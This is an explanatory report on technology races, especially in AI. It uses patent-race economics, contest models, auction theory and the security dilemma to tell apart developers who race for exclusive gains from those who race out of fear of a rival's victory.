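# Do developers race for exclusive gains or from fear of a rival?

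## The two motives and how to tell them apart

In a technology race, two or more developers each try to build a new technology first. The developers may be companies or states, and the people who work for them may have their own reasons for racing. Economists have mainly studied races between firms that want the same patent, while scholars of international relations have studied technology races as arms races. Both kinds of research are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments spend heavily to stay ahead of one another.

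A developer may join a race because it wants gains that only the winner can keep, or because it fears what a rival would do with the technology. Suppose a company spends $25 million to become the only seller of a profitable product, and a government laboratory spends $25 million to keep a hostile state from owning a weapon that the laboratory's own government doesn't want to use. Their spending looks the same, but if everyone in both races were stopped at once, the company would lose its chance of a profit, while the laboratory would have everything it wanted. A policy that works on one may therefore have no effect on the other.

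### What a developer can win or lose

Gains draw a developer into a race only if the winner can keep them. A benefit is excludable if its holder can keep others from enjoying it. Software is excludable because copy protection or copyright lets the owner shut out anyone who has not paid, even though a copy costs almost nothing to make. It is harder to exclude others from the know-how behind a new technology. Romer, in *Endogenous Technological Change*, a paper on the sources of economic growth, classed technology as nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for the next, and as only partially excludable. A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, but Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, points out that patents protect weakly in many industries. Inventors in those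 industries may rely on secrecy, or on the large further investments that an imitator would have to make.

Write W for a developer's payoff if it wins the race, L for its payoff if a rival wins, and N for its payoff if nobody builds the technology and things stay as they are today. None of these includes the cost of racing. N is zero unless another value appears, so a positive number means better off than today and a negative number means worse off. The stake is the whole difference between winning and losing, and it splits into two parts:

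W − L = (W − N) + (N − L)

The gain motive is W − N, how much better off than today the developer would be if it won. The fear motive is N − L, how much worse off than today it would be if a rival won. If the product in the example is worth $100 million to its only seller, the company has a W of 100 and an L of 0, so its stake of 100 is all gain. The laboratory has a W of 0, because winning would only keep things as they are, and an L of −100, so its stake is also 100 but comes entirely from fear.

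Missing out is not fear in this sense. A company that loses the race may be very disappointed, but if L equals N, it is back where it started. L can even be higher than N. Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied competition between two firms in which the one that fails to innovate can license or copy the innovation, and may benefit from its rival's discovery. Suppose the winner gets 100, the imitator gets 60, and N is 0. The gain motive is 100, but N − L is −60, so the stake is only 40. This developer would like to win, but it would rather see its rival win than see nobody build the technology.

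Fear of a rival can be fear for one's profits as well as for one's safety. Gilbert reviews a 1982 model, his own with David Newbery, in which an established monopolist and a newcomer bid for the patent on a new technology. In an illustrative case, the monopolist earns 60 today, would earn 70 with the patent, and would earn 20 competing against a newcomer that held it. The newcomer earns nothing today and would earn 30 with the patent. The monopolist's stake is 50, the difference between winning and losing the patent, and 40 of that is the loss it fears. The newcomer's stake is 30, all of it gain. The monopolist therefore outbids the newcomer, mostly to keep what it already has. So two developers in the same race can have opposite motives.

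If an AI system escaped human control, the damage might fall on everyone, whoever had built it. Such a shared danger would lower W and L by the same amount and cancel out of W − L, so it is left out of both here and enters the calculations separately. It gives a developer a reason to wish that nobody built the technology, but no reason to be the one who builds it. Often, though, a developer believes that its rivals would be more careless. The extra danger from a rival's victory is then not shared, so it lowers L and counts towards the fear motive.

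### Temptation and exposure

Psychologists and sociologists who run experiments on cooperation also use the terms greed and fear, but they measure something else. In their games, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect, which in a race means holding back or racing. Each player gets R (reward) if both hold back and P (punishment) if both race. If only one races, that player gets T (temptation) and the other gets S (sucker). A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

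In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the highest payoff, followed by R, P and S. *Sex Differences in Cooperation*, Simpson and Van Vugt's review of such experiments, uses the values 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the other player holds back, racing yields 4 (T) and restraint yields 3 (R). If the other player races, racing yields 2 (P) and restraint yields 1 (S). Each player does better by racing whatever the other does, so mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 if both had held back.

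Swapping the two highest payoffs, so that R exceeds T, turns the game into a stag hunt, which Simpson and Van Vugt call Assurance. Each player now prefers to hold back if they are sure the other will, but still prefers to race if they expect the other to race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

The experimenters define greed as T − R, what a player gains by racing while the other holds back, and fear as P − S, what a player loses by holding back while the other races. This report calls T − R temptation and P − S exposure, to distinguish them from the two motives. A prisoner's dilemma has both, while a stag hunt has only exposure. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, 2019), a paper written at OpenAI, applies the same ideas to AI developers. Its list of conditions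 that favour cooperation includes "low advantage", which is low temptation, and "low exposure", together with trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating and large shared losses from failing to cooperate.

Exposure is easy to mistake for the fear motive, which matters when reading the experiments. Exposure compares how a player fares by racing with how it fares by standing aside, given that its rival races. The fear motive compares how the player fares if the rival wins with how it fares today. The company in the earlier example would be no worse off than today if a competitor won, so its fear motive is zero. Its exposure is positive, because it would give up its own chance of the prize by standing aside while the competitor races. If such a player races because its rival is racing, experimenters record this as fear, although nothing the rival could do with the prize would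 hurt the player.

### Why spending does not reveal the motive

The company and the laboratory spend the same amount, and a simple model of a race explains why. Suppose that a developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, so that one that spends three times as much as its rival wins three times in four. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who introduced it in 1980. A developer that spends x against a rival that spends y can expect

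W · x/(x + y) + L · y/(x + y) − x

One more unit of spending raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², and each unit of chance is worth W − L. It therefore pays to go on spending until (W − L) · y/(x + y)² has fallen to 1. If the rival has the same stake, both settle on the same amount, so y equals x and the condition becomes (W − L)/4x = 1. Each developer spends

x = (W − L)/4

and wins half the time. Its expected payoff is the average of W and L, less its spending, which comes to

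(W + 3L)/4

Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014), in *Strategically equivalent contests*, derive both results within a broader family of contests that also allows for different costs and for spillovers between the players. They call two contests strategically equivalent if a player's best answer to any move by the rival is the same in both, and they show that such contests can still leave the players with different payoffs. In the simple contest, the best answer to a rival's spending of y is √((W − L)y) − y, which depends on W and L only through the stake, W − L. An observer who watched how a developer responded to each of its rival's moves could therefore learn the size of the stake but not the size of its two parts.

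Now take three developers, each facing a rival with the same stake of 100:

- With W = 100 and L = 0, the developer spends 25 and can expect a payoff of 25.
- With W = 50 and L = −50, it spends 25 and can expect −25.
- With W = 0 and L = −100, it spends 25 and can expect −75.

Developers spend the same amount in each case because the stake is the same, but their expected result ranges from a fair profit to a heavy loss. A developer with an expected payoff of −75 still races, since standing aside would mean certain defeat and a payoff of −100. Rivals can also have different motives. If the company and the laboratory raced each other with the same stake of 100 each, both would still spend 25, but the company could expect to gain 25 and the laboratory could expect to lose 75.

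N does not appear in the formula for spending because somebody always wins the contest. The possibility that nobody builds the technology matters only if the developers can call the race off. The result also assumes that players are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about the average payoff and not the spread around it. Chowdhury and Sheremeta warn that without this assumption the players may spend different amounts, and the contest may have more than one equilibrium. They also assume that W is above zero, which puts a developer that races purely from fear just at the edge of their model. The arithmetic still works for that developer, because spending depends on W and L only through the difference between them.

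### What an offer to halt reveals

A verified mutual halt is an agreement that all rivals stop, with checks good enough that each can rely on it. It gives every developer N, which is zero, so a developer should refuse the halt if its expected payoff from racing is above zero and accept it if the payoff is below zero. Of the three developers above, only the one with W = 100 and L = 0 refuses, so their responses to the halt reveal the difference in motive.

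A developer switches between accepting and refusing a halt where W + 3L = 0, which is where the gain motive is exactly three times the fear motive. With a stake of 100, that means a W of 75 and an L of −25. The gain motive has to be larger than the fear motive at this point because a race costs money that a halt would save. A developer with W = 70 and L = −30 has more to gain than to fear, yet it can expect −5 from racing and would prefer to stop. Accepting a halt therefore shows that a developer has some fear motive, provided that nothing else makes the halt attractive, but not that fear is the larger motive. A refusal is more informative, since it shows that the gain motive is more than three times the fear motive.

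Having more rivals makes a halt even more attractive. With three developers in the race, each has an expected payoff of (W + 8L)/9, so a developer refuses to halt only if its gain motive is more than eight times its fear motive. But a developer with no fear motive refuses however many rivals it has, because its expected payoff shrinks with each added rival but never falls below zero.

To see why the halt must be verified, suppose that each developer either spends 25, as before, or spends nothing, and that nobody builds the technology if both spend nothing. If only one races, it is certain to win and gets W − 25, while the other gets L. Each of the three developers then faces a different game.

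| W and L | Races alone (T) | Both hold back (R) | Both race (P) | Holds back alone (S) | Temptation (T − R) | Exposure (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 0 | 75 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 25 |
| 50 and −50 | 25 | 0 | −25 | −50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0 and −100 | −25 | 0 | −75 | −100 | −25 | 25 |

With payoffs of 100 for winning and 0 for losing, a developer prefers even a race against a rival to mutual restraint, so it has no reason to agree to a halt. Payoffs of 50 and −50 produce a prisoner's dilemma. The developer would agree to a halt but could gain 25 by secretly breaking it, so only good checks can make it comply. Payoffs of 0 and −100 produce a stag hunt. The developer doesn't want to cheat and would resume racing only if it came to doubt the rival, so it needs checks for reassurance that the rival is complying.

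Exposure is 25 in every row, while the fear motive ranges from 0 to 100. In this contest exposure always equals a quarter of the stake, so it is no better than spending as a guide to motive. Temptation differs between the developers because it equals the gain motive minus the cost of racing alone. One could therefore ask a developer that accepts a verified halt whether it would also keep a halt that nobody could check, if it felt sure that the others were keeping it. With a stake of 100, it would do so only if its W were below 25. This threshold depends on the cost of racing alone. If a lone racer could win by spending 5, it would be tempted whenever W exceeded 5.

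### Races against time

A real race determines when a discovery is made as well as who makes it, and until then the status quo continues. Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989) modeled such a race in *Strategic R&D Policy*. In their model, two firms, or two countries, spend on research at a steady rate, and the more one of them spends, the more likely it is to make the discovery in any given month. The outcome depends on the balance between two forces, which Beath and his colleagues named the profit incentive and the competitive threat.

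Ulph and Winters (1994), in *Strategic Manpower Policy and International Trade*, define the profit incentive as the amount a firm would spend if its rival spent nothing. It depends mainly on the difference between the firm's profits with the new technology and its profits today, W − N. They define the competitive threat as the amount the firm would spend if its rival were spending so heavily that it was almost certain to succeed at once. This depends mainly on the difference between the firm's profits if it wins and its profits if the rival wins, W − L.

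The profit incentive (W − N) is therefore the same as the gain motive. The competitive threat (W − L), despite its name, measures the whole stake. A company with a W of 100 and an N and L of 0 has nothing to lose, yet its competitive threat is 100. Subtracting the profit incentive from the competitive threat leaves the fear motive: (W − L) − (W − N) = N − L.

In a race against time, spending depends partly on the motive. *Innovation and product market concentration* (Delbono and Lambertini, 2017) uses a similar model of a race between identical firms and reports that each firm's effort rises with both W − N and W − L. Two companies with payoffs of 100 and 0 would therefore spend more than two laboratories with payoffs of 0 and −100, although the stake is the same. The companies want the discovery soon, while the laboratories gain nothing from an early date and care only about not coming second.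 A laboratory would spend nothing against an idle rival, so if both are idle, neither has a reason to start. If one does start, the other has to respond, much as in the stag hunt. But an observer could hardly infer motives from a budget without also knowing the stake, the cost of research and how much the developers value early profits over later ones.

A developer's response to a rival's pace looks like a more promising way to tell the motives apart. Ulph and Winters explain that if the competitive threat exceeds the profit incentive, a firm raises its spending when its rival does, because stopping the rival matters more to it than an early discovery. They expect this to be the usual case where firms cannot copy one another, and they regard the result as wasteful for both sides. Since the threat exceeds the incentive because of the fear motive, one might conclude that any developer who speeds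 up when a rival does is afraid.

A firm may speed up in response to a rival even when losing would leave it no worse off than before the race. In *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, Doraszelski (2008) found that a firm responds this way whenever the loser's payoff, L, is lower than the value of staying in the race, meaning the total payoff the firm can expect if the race continues. In one of his numerical examples, the winner gets 0.23, the loser gets nothing, and staying in the race is worth about 0.064 to each firm. Because losing would end its chance of that 0.064, each firm speeds up when its rival does. In another example, the loser can copy the invention immediately and for free, so both firms get 0.23. Staying in the race is then worth about 0.158, which is less than the loser's payoff, so each firm slows down when the other speeds up and lets it do the work.

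A developer that would be worse off than today if a rival won always has an L below the value of staying in, so it always speeds up when the rival pulls ahead. A developer that slows down in that situation therefore has no fear motive, but one that speeds up may be afraid or may simply want the prize.

### Limits of the halt test

An offer to halt remains the better test of the two, but a developer can welcome a halt for several reasons other than fear of a rival. For AI, the most important is shared danger. Suppose the company with payoffs of 100 and 0 also faces a danger that lowers its payoff by 30 whoever builds the technology. Its expected payoff from racing falls from 25 to −5, so it now accepts a verified halt. But its stake is still 100, so it still spends 25 until a halt is in force. A developer can thus sincerely call for everyone to stop while racing at full speed, without particularly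 fearing any rival. One way to tell shared danger from the fear motive is to imagine a trusted ally in the rival's place. That should reassure a developer that fears what the rival would do with the technology, but not one worried about shared danger, which is the same whoever wins.

A leader may also want a halt to freeze its lead. Suppose two companies would each get 100 from winning and 0 from losing, but until someone builds the new technology, one earns 40 from its existing products and the other earns nothing. Racing is worth 25 to each. The leader prefers a halt, which is worth 40 to it, and the follower refuses. By the definitions above, the leader has a fear motive of 40, just as the established monopolist did. But it fears for its market position, and the halt would protect an exclusive gain it already holds. The terms of the offer can help distinguish this motive from a fear of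 how the rival would use the technology. A leader that only wants to keep others from misusing the new technology has less reason to object if the agreement lets them catch up with its existing products.

A company that expects other companies or a foreign government to reject a halt can endorse one and improve its reputation without giving anything up. Actions that require a sacrifice deserve more weight, such as letting inspectors in, funding verification methods before anyone demands them, or stopping when the others stop. Refusing a halt is evidence that a developer is racing for the gains only if the developer believes the halt would hold. A developer that refuses because it does not trust the checks is reacting to its exposure, which was the same for all three developers in the table.

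## How exclusive gains produce a race

Firms will race for a prize that only one of them can keep, even if they have nothing to fear from one another. In most economic models of patent races, the first inventor gets a fixed reward and everyone else gets nothing, so L and N are both zero and the stake consists entirely of gain. As in the earlier races against time, spending also makes the discovery happen sooner.

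### Why firms overspend

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, modeled several identical firms that each pay an amount x for research at the start. The payment buys a yearly rate of discovery, h(x). A rate of 0.1 means roughly a one-in-ten chance of success in the coming year. Paying more raises the rate, although beyond some point each extra dollar adds less. Past effort doesn't count: a firm that has searched in vain for five years is no closer to success than on its first day. If a is the combined rate of all its rivals and r is the interest rate, a firm can expect

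W · h(x)/(a + h(x) + r) − x

The fraction is the firm's share of all the research under way, discounted for the wait until discovery. A firm that spends more makes an early discovery more likely and reduces its rivals' chances of winning, and it profits from both. But the second gain is only a transfer from its rivals. Because each firm ignores its rivals' loss, they all spend more than would be best for them jointly.

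Suppose two firms compete to make a discovery worth $90 million to whichever gets there first, and the interest rate is 10%. Spending $10 million gives a firm a discovery rate of 0.1 per year, and spending four times as much only doubles that rate. If one firm spends $10 million, the other does best by spending the same, and each can expect a profit of $20 million. If they agreed to spend about $5.4 million each, the discovery would take 6.8 years on average instead of five, but each could expect $21.4 million. Without enforcement, the agreement would not hold, because a firm that secretly spent $10.5 million could expect almost $23 million.

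Loury also found that too many firms enter the race, because each newcomer ignores what its entry costs the others. If research is inefficient on a small scale, firms keep entering until none can expect a profit. Each firm spends less as more enter, but the discovery still comes sooner because more firms are searching.

That last pattern depends on how firms pay for research. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Lee and Wilde, 1980) reformulates Loury's model so that firms pay a running cost that stops as soon as anyone succeeds. In this version, each firm spends more when it faces more rivals. More rivals make an early defeat more likely, which makes a large upfront payment less worthwhile, but a running cost ends with the race. AI developers have both kinds of cost, since they buy chips in advance and pay wages as they go. In both models, though, each firm spends more than is best for the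 group, and too many firms enter.

A race that wastes money from the firms' point of view can still produce too little research for society. In both models, the winner's prize is the whole benefit of the discovery, but Gilbert notes that most studies find a higher return to society than to the firm that pays for the research.

A bigger prize may even slow discovery. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, studied firms that can find a better research method on the way to a final product. With a moderate prize, a firm patents the method and licenses it to its rival, so both work faster. With a very large prize, the firm may keep the method secret to protect its chance of winning. This happens only if the law strongly protects a firm that secretly used a method before someone else patented it.

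### How pre-emption uses up the prize

Firms also compete over when to act. *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) describes the choice facing two firms that could adopt a cost-saving technology. Each firm weighs the profit that the first adopter takes from its rival against the money it may save by waiting until adoption is cheaper.

If going first is worth much more than going second, two competing firms will each try to move before the other. Suppose a firm without rivals would adopt a new technology in year six, when going first is worth $50 million. Going first is worth $10 million less for each year earlier, while going second is always worth $10 million. Each firm wants to adopt just before the other, so the first adoption moves earlier until year two, when going first and second are worth the same. The firms have then lost the whole $40 million advantage by adopting too early.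 Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of pre-emption makes the two positions equally valuable in a market of two firms, but that this does not hold generally in larger markets.

They also found that two firms can both adopt late if the gain from going first is small enough. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, reached a similar result for research projects of uncertain value. A firm that starts may provoke its rival to start at once, so both may hold back for longer than a single firm would, much as long-distance runners stay in a pack until someone sprints. Weeds's term "fear of preemption" refers to exposure rather than the fear motive.

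### When followers give up and when they catch up

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that a tiny head start can end a race. In their model, a firm's chance of discovery grows with its research experience, and the prize is large enough for one firm to profit but not for two if both stay in to the end. The leader is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against an active rival. The leader won't quit after that, so the follower has to. A follower that foresees this drops out at the start, even if its chance of making the discovery first would have been almost as good as the leader's.

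The follower needs some hope of taking the lead, which it has if research comes in stages and it might finish the first stage before the leader, or if the leader learns of the follower's efforts only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues found that in those cases firms compete hard while they are close, and one drops out when the gap becomes wide.

In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), the follower eventually works harder than the leader. Both firms build up knowledge that improves their later chances, so the leader can ease off and rely on what it already knows. If each addition to knowledge helps more than the last, the follower may still spend less than the leader early on. Doraszelski cites four empirical studies suggesting that followers try to catch up in at least some industries. In the well-known race to sequence the human genome, the publicly funded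 Human Genome Project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 when Celera Genomics challenged it in 1998. Celera had started well behind but completed a draft in 2000. The models disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what a follower can still achieve, so a gap in ability is weak evidence of whether a race is over.

Cheap imitation can also slow a race, as in the earlier example where the loser could copy the winner's invention for free. Going second may even be better. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models a new product that improves steadily until a firm decides to sell it. If customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, one firm sells a basic version early, while the other waits, sells a better one and earns more in total. Neither firm needs to rush, because the later seller still has a market after the early seller's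 temporary monopoly.

Imitation can be unprofitable even when legal protection is weak. Gilbert describes a market in which two firms with the same technology would cut prices down to cost. Once one firm has the technology, a second would earn nothing by developing it, so it would not try. The first firm then has a monopoly without a patent, as long as the second cannot copy the technology for free.

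### How long an AI lead lasts

The weights of an open-weight AI model, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public, so anyone with suitable computers can download and run it. When such a model matches the best closed model from an earlier date, the leader can no longer keep others from that level of ability. The time open-weight models take to catch up is a rough measure of how long the gain stayed exclusive.

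Epoch AI, a research organization, found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026. It had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released it a month earlier, so the gap narrows with each open release and widens again until the next one. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

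The gap does not seem to be closing steadily. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend on one widely used index and found that open models would catch up on that date. It then cast doubt on this forecast by showing that the average delay across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months. On the predicted day, Raschka's count, which uses a related index, still showed a delay of three months. Some skills also take longer to spread. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found a longer delay in cybersecurity, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a delay of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly from photographs.

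Companies with closed models are even closer to one another. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the top score on Epoch's general index in October 2026, and a Google model and another Anthropic model tied just behind them. When rivals tie for the top score, no company has exclusive control of the highest level of ability. But a few companies with closed models can still charge well above cost, whereas an open model lets any firm with enough computers offer the same service.

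All these figures compare publicly available models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the technical lead is longer than the commercial one.

Prices show how much of the gain the leader keeps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model in September was three points behind the closed leader on a general index and cost 60% as much. An open model was two points behind Claude Fable 5, an expensive Anthropic model, at 30% of the price. Given a delay of about four months, these figures suggest very roughly that a customer who waits that long can save 40% to 70% on nearly the same ability. Measuring how fast the price of a fixed ability falls would require tracking the cheapest model above a given score from month to month, including price cuts by the leaders.

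Followers may capture some of the leader's gain through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A company cannot sell its model's answers without letting customers see them, so secrecy protects the weights better than the behavior. But a four-month delay is not enough to show how much a follower copied and how much it worked out for itself. The leader loses its exclusive position either way, but blocking distillation would slow only the followers that depend on it.

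Customers may stay with a leader because they need the most capable model or because switching is inconvenient. In Mozilla's comparison, open and closed models could both handle tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but only closed models could handle tasks of eight to twelve hours. Only the hardest work is therefore exclusive to the leaders, and the threshold rises as the followers improve. Open models are already heavily used. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open models for its customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for software developers at the end of March. The cheapest uses may account for much of this volume, so it is a poor guide to profit, but these customers are evidently not tied to the leaders. Cloutier and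 colleagues also describe a worry among investors that good, cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity and destroy the leaders' margins.

### What reaches users and other countries

Much of the benefit of AI goes to people who own no part of an AI company. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs offline on their phones. Because this kind of benefit reaches people whichever company wins, it cancels out of the stake, as shared danger does. It is a reason to want the technology built, but not to insist on building it first.

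The same holds for a government that counts its citizens' benefits among its own. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. If a country can use foreign models, or match them within a year, losing the race delays most of these benefits for its citizens. The gains that remain exclusive are those that depend on having the leading companies at home, such as their profits and taxes, or on having a military advantage during the delay.

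Know-how spreads more slowly than finished models. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included full information about the training data. Users can run and adapt such a model but cannot easily reproduce it, and they learn only part of what they would need to build its successor. An AI company may therefore keep its method exclusive for longer than it leads on any one test.

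### Could self-improving AI make a lead permanent?

A lead of a few months would be worth far more if AI systems came to do most of the research on their successors. The leader's better system would do better research and produce a still better system, so the same delay would mean a much larger gap in ability. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to one month and the delay stayed the same, the ratio would be 2^4.4, or about 21.

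Such a leader could also keep its best system for internal use, so that no rival could train on its outputs. Fudenberg and colleagues expect a follower to quit when past success makes further success more likely and those behind have little hope of taking the lead. The leader's research would meet both conditions.

But faster progress does not by itself make a lead permanent. A follower that reaches the same self-improving stage 4.4 months later can then accelerate in the same way. If progress slows because improvements become harder to find or computers run short, the follower closes most of the gap. To gain a lasting monopoly, the leader would have to use the interval to stop the follower, for example by buying up the supply of chips, taking the customers whose payments fund the follower's research, or persuading investors that the follower can no longer win.

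The evidence so far favors the doubters, though not decisively. Several companies remain close together at the top, and Mozilla estimates that the task length of open models doubles every 3.9 months, faster than that of closed models. Epoch's general index shows a slight trend in the opposite direction, with open models' lag growing from three months to four. Neither trend comes from a period in which AI systems did nearly all the research, so a strong feedback loop could still change the pattern. The dispute depends on whether that loop would run faster than knowledge leaks out, and on whether a follower could afford to stay in the race until it caught up.

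Even a lasting monopoly may bring its owner little profit. Riordan and Salant (1994) studied two firms that compete on price and repeatedly choose when to adopt improved technologies. One firm makes every adoption and stays dominant, but its profits, discounted to the start, total zero because it has to adopt so early to keep the other out. The result may not hold where firms compete less fiercely, but it suggests that a developer who correctly expects a permanent monopoly could still be wrong to expect large profits from racing for it.

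The gain motive is much weaker if a lead cannot last. Suppose the most capable model earns its owner an extra $10 million a month, and the interest rate is 1% a month. A permanent lead is worth $1 billion, while a four-month lead is worth about $39 million. If the loser can match the model after those four months, its payoff L rises above zero and the stake shrinks further. The company can try to win the next lead too, but it has to pay for that race. A developer that expects only short leads should therefore be much more willing to accept a verified mutual halt than one that expects a permanent monopoly, even if both are equally afraid of their rivals.

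An established leader gains even less because its new model takes sales from its old one, which economists call the replacement effect. Like the monopolist in the earlier patent example, the leader may still spend heavily to protect its existing income.

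## How fear of a rival's dominance produces a race

Fear can lead a developer to pay for something it has no use for. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, point out that neither the United States nor Russia had any direct interest in these outdated weapons, but both worried about other countries getting them. Both countries therefore rewarded Ukraine for dismantling its arsenal. In 1994 the United States gave $350 million towards the dismantling and another $550 million in aid and gifts, and Russia apparently cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt.

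### Paying to keep something from a rival

Jehiel and colleagues modeled a sale in which each buyer has a value for owning the object and suffers a loss if another buyer gets it, with the size of the loss depending on which buyer that is. Both amounts are measured from the status quo, in which the seller keeps the object, so the value of owning it is the gain motive, W − N, and the loss is the fear motive, N − L. A buyer would pay up to the sum of the two, which is its stake, to own the object rather than see the rival own it.

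Suppose a buyer values an object at 0 but would lose 20 if a rival held it. The rival values it at 15 and would lose nothing if the buyer held it. In an ordinary auction, the fearful buyer will bid up to 20, so it wins at a price just above 15. It is about 15 worse off than if the object had never come up for sale, but it would have been 20 worse off if it had lost.

The seller may earn even more by selling nothing. Suppose two buyers each value the object at 5 and would each lose 20 if the other got it. If the seller sells to one of them, it can collect at most 25, 5 for the object itself and 20 for keeping it from the other buyer. But the seller can instead threaten to give the object to the other buyer if either one refuses to pay. Each buyer will pay up to 20 to prevent that, so the seller can collect 40 and keep the object.

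Both buyers have then paid 20 to stay where they were. They would be better off if neither dealt with the seller, but Jehiel and colleagues show that this boycott is unstable. If one buyer stays away, the other can get the object for slightly less than the 5 it is worth, and the first loses 20. In the report's terms, the boycott fails because of exposure, even though each buyer would lose far more from the other's purchase than it would gain from its own.

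The seller's threat and its promise not to sell later work only if the buyers believe them. Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can bind itself to both. Ukraine could make its promise credible by destroying the missiles, but a developer that offers to give up a technology has no equally simple way to destroy what its researchers know.

### Patents that nobody uses

Firms can also buy a technology to keep it from a rival. In the earlier example from Gilbert and Newbery's 1982 model, the monopolist wanted the patent partly for the extra profit it would bring. Suppose instead that the patent covers a substitute that is no better than the monopolist's existing product. The monopolist earns 100 now and would still earn 100 with the patent. If a newcomer won the patent, the two would share the market and earn 30 each. The monopolist therefore wants the patent only for fear of losing 70,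 while the newcomer wants it to gain 30. The monopolist can win by bidding just over 30, and it has no reason to make the product afterwards, so the patent becomes what economists call a sleeping patent.

The monopolist outbids the newcomer because competition lowers total profit. The two firms would earn 60 between them, while a monopoly earns 100. If they competed harder and earned only 10 each, the monopolist would lose 90 from the newcomer's entry, while the newcomer would gain only 10. An established firm can therefore be most anxious to control a technology that would earn a newcomer little profit.

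Delbono and Lambertini (2022), in *Innovation and the persistence of monopoly under diseconomies of scope or scale*, worked out when a monopolist would buy a patent and leave it unused. They rate the similarity of the old and new products from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect substitutes). Above about 0.83, a monopolist selling only its old product earns more than two competing firms would earn together, so it can afford to outbid a newcomer for the patent and not use it. Below that level, it can outbid the newcomer only if it sells both products. If making both is much more expensive than making each separately, the newcomer wins the patent.

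Gilbert notes that this kind of pre-emption also requires the patent to be the only way into the market. If three different patents would each let a newcomer in, the monopolist would do better to accept competition, because blocking all three would cost about 90, more than the 70 it wants to protect.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that the firms could make a deal after the race. A newcomer that wins the patent can sell it to the monopolist for any price between 30 and 70, and both will be better off than if they competed. The monopolist therefore doesn't need to outspend a newcomer that is better at research. Salant concludes that if firms can resell patents, the more efficient researcher always wins and nobody patents to pre-empt a rival. Fear still affects the price of the deal but no longer drives the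 race. For this to work, the law must allow the sale, and the winner must prefer money to using the technology. A hostile government that wanted a weapon might not sell it at any price the other side could pay.

Reinganum replied in 1983 that the newcomer may work harder than the monopolist if nobody can be sure when research will succeed. Her model concerns a drastic innovation, one so good that its owner can ignore competition from the old technology. Suppose that the monopolist earns 60 today, the winner will earn 100, and the loser will earn nothing. Both firms have a stake of 100 and would bid the same amount in an auction. But the monopolist's gain motive is only 40, because it already earns 60, while the newcomer's is 100. As in the earlier races against time, a larger gain motive makes a firm want the discovery sooner, so the newcomer invests more.

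Gilbert reports that Reinganum's result extends to some smaller innovations but not all. In plausible numerical examples where the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, a monopolist invests more than twice as much as the newcomer, even though research is uncertain. Delbono and Lambertini also deny that uncertainty alone explains why Reinganum's model disagrees with Gilbert and Newbery's. They show that without uncertainty, a newcomer can win the kind of contest Gilbert and Newbery studied, and a monopolist can win the kind Reinganum studied, if production costs behave differently. An established firm is therefore most likely to spend heavily out of fear when a rival is close to success and its arrival would destroy much of the firm's existing profit.

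### How measures taken for safety look like threats

Unlike the firms in these models, which know what their rivals would do with a patent, governments seldom know what a rival state would do with a weapon. This uncertainty can start a race between states that would both prefer to avoid one. In *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, Jervis (1978) explained that no authority stands above states to protect them, so each has to provide for its own safety, and many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. If a state builds missiles because it fears an attack, its neighbor sees that they could be used against it and builds its own, which seems to confirm the first state's fears.

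Jervis argued that this dilemma is more severe when attack is easier than defense. Suppose a state has to spend $1.50 to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. If one state spends $100 million, the other needs $150 million to feel safe. The first then needs $225 million, and so on, and the two can never both be safe. If 50 cents is enough to offset a dollar, two states that spend $100 million each already have twice what they need, and neither has to respond to a small increase by the other.

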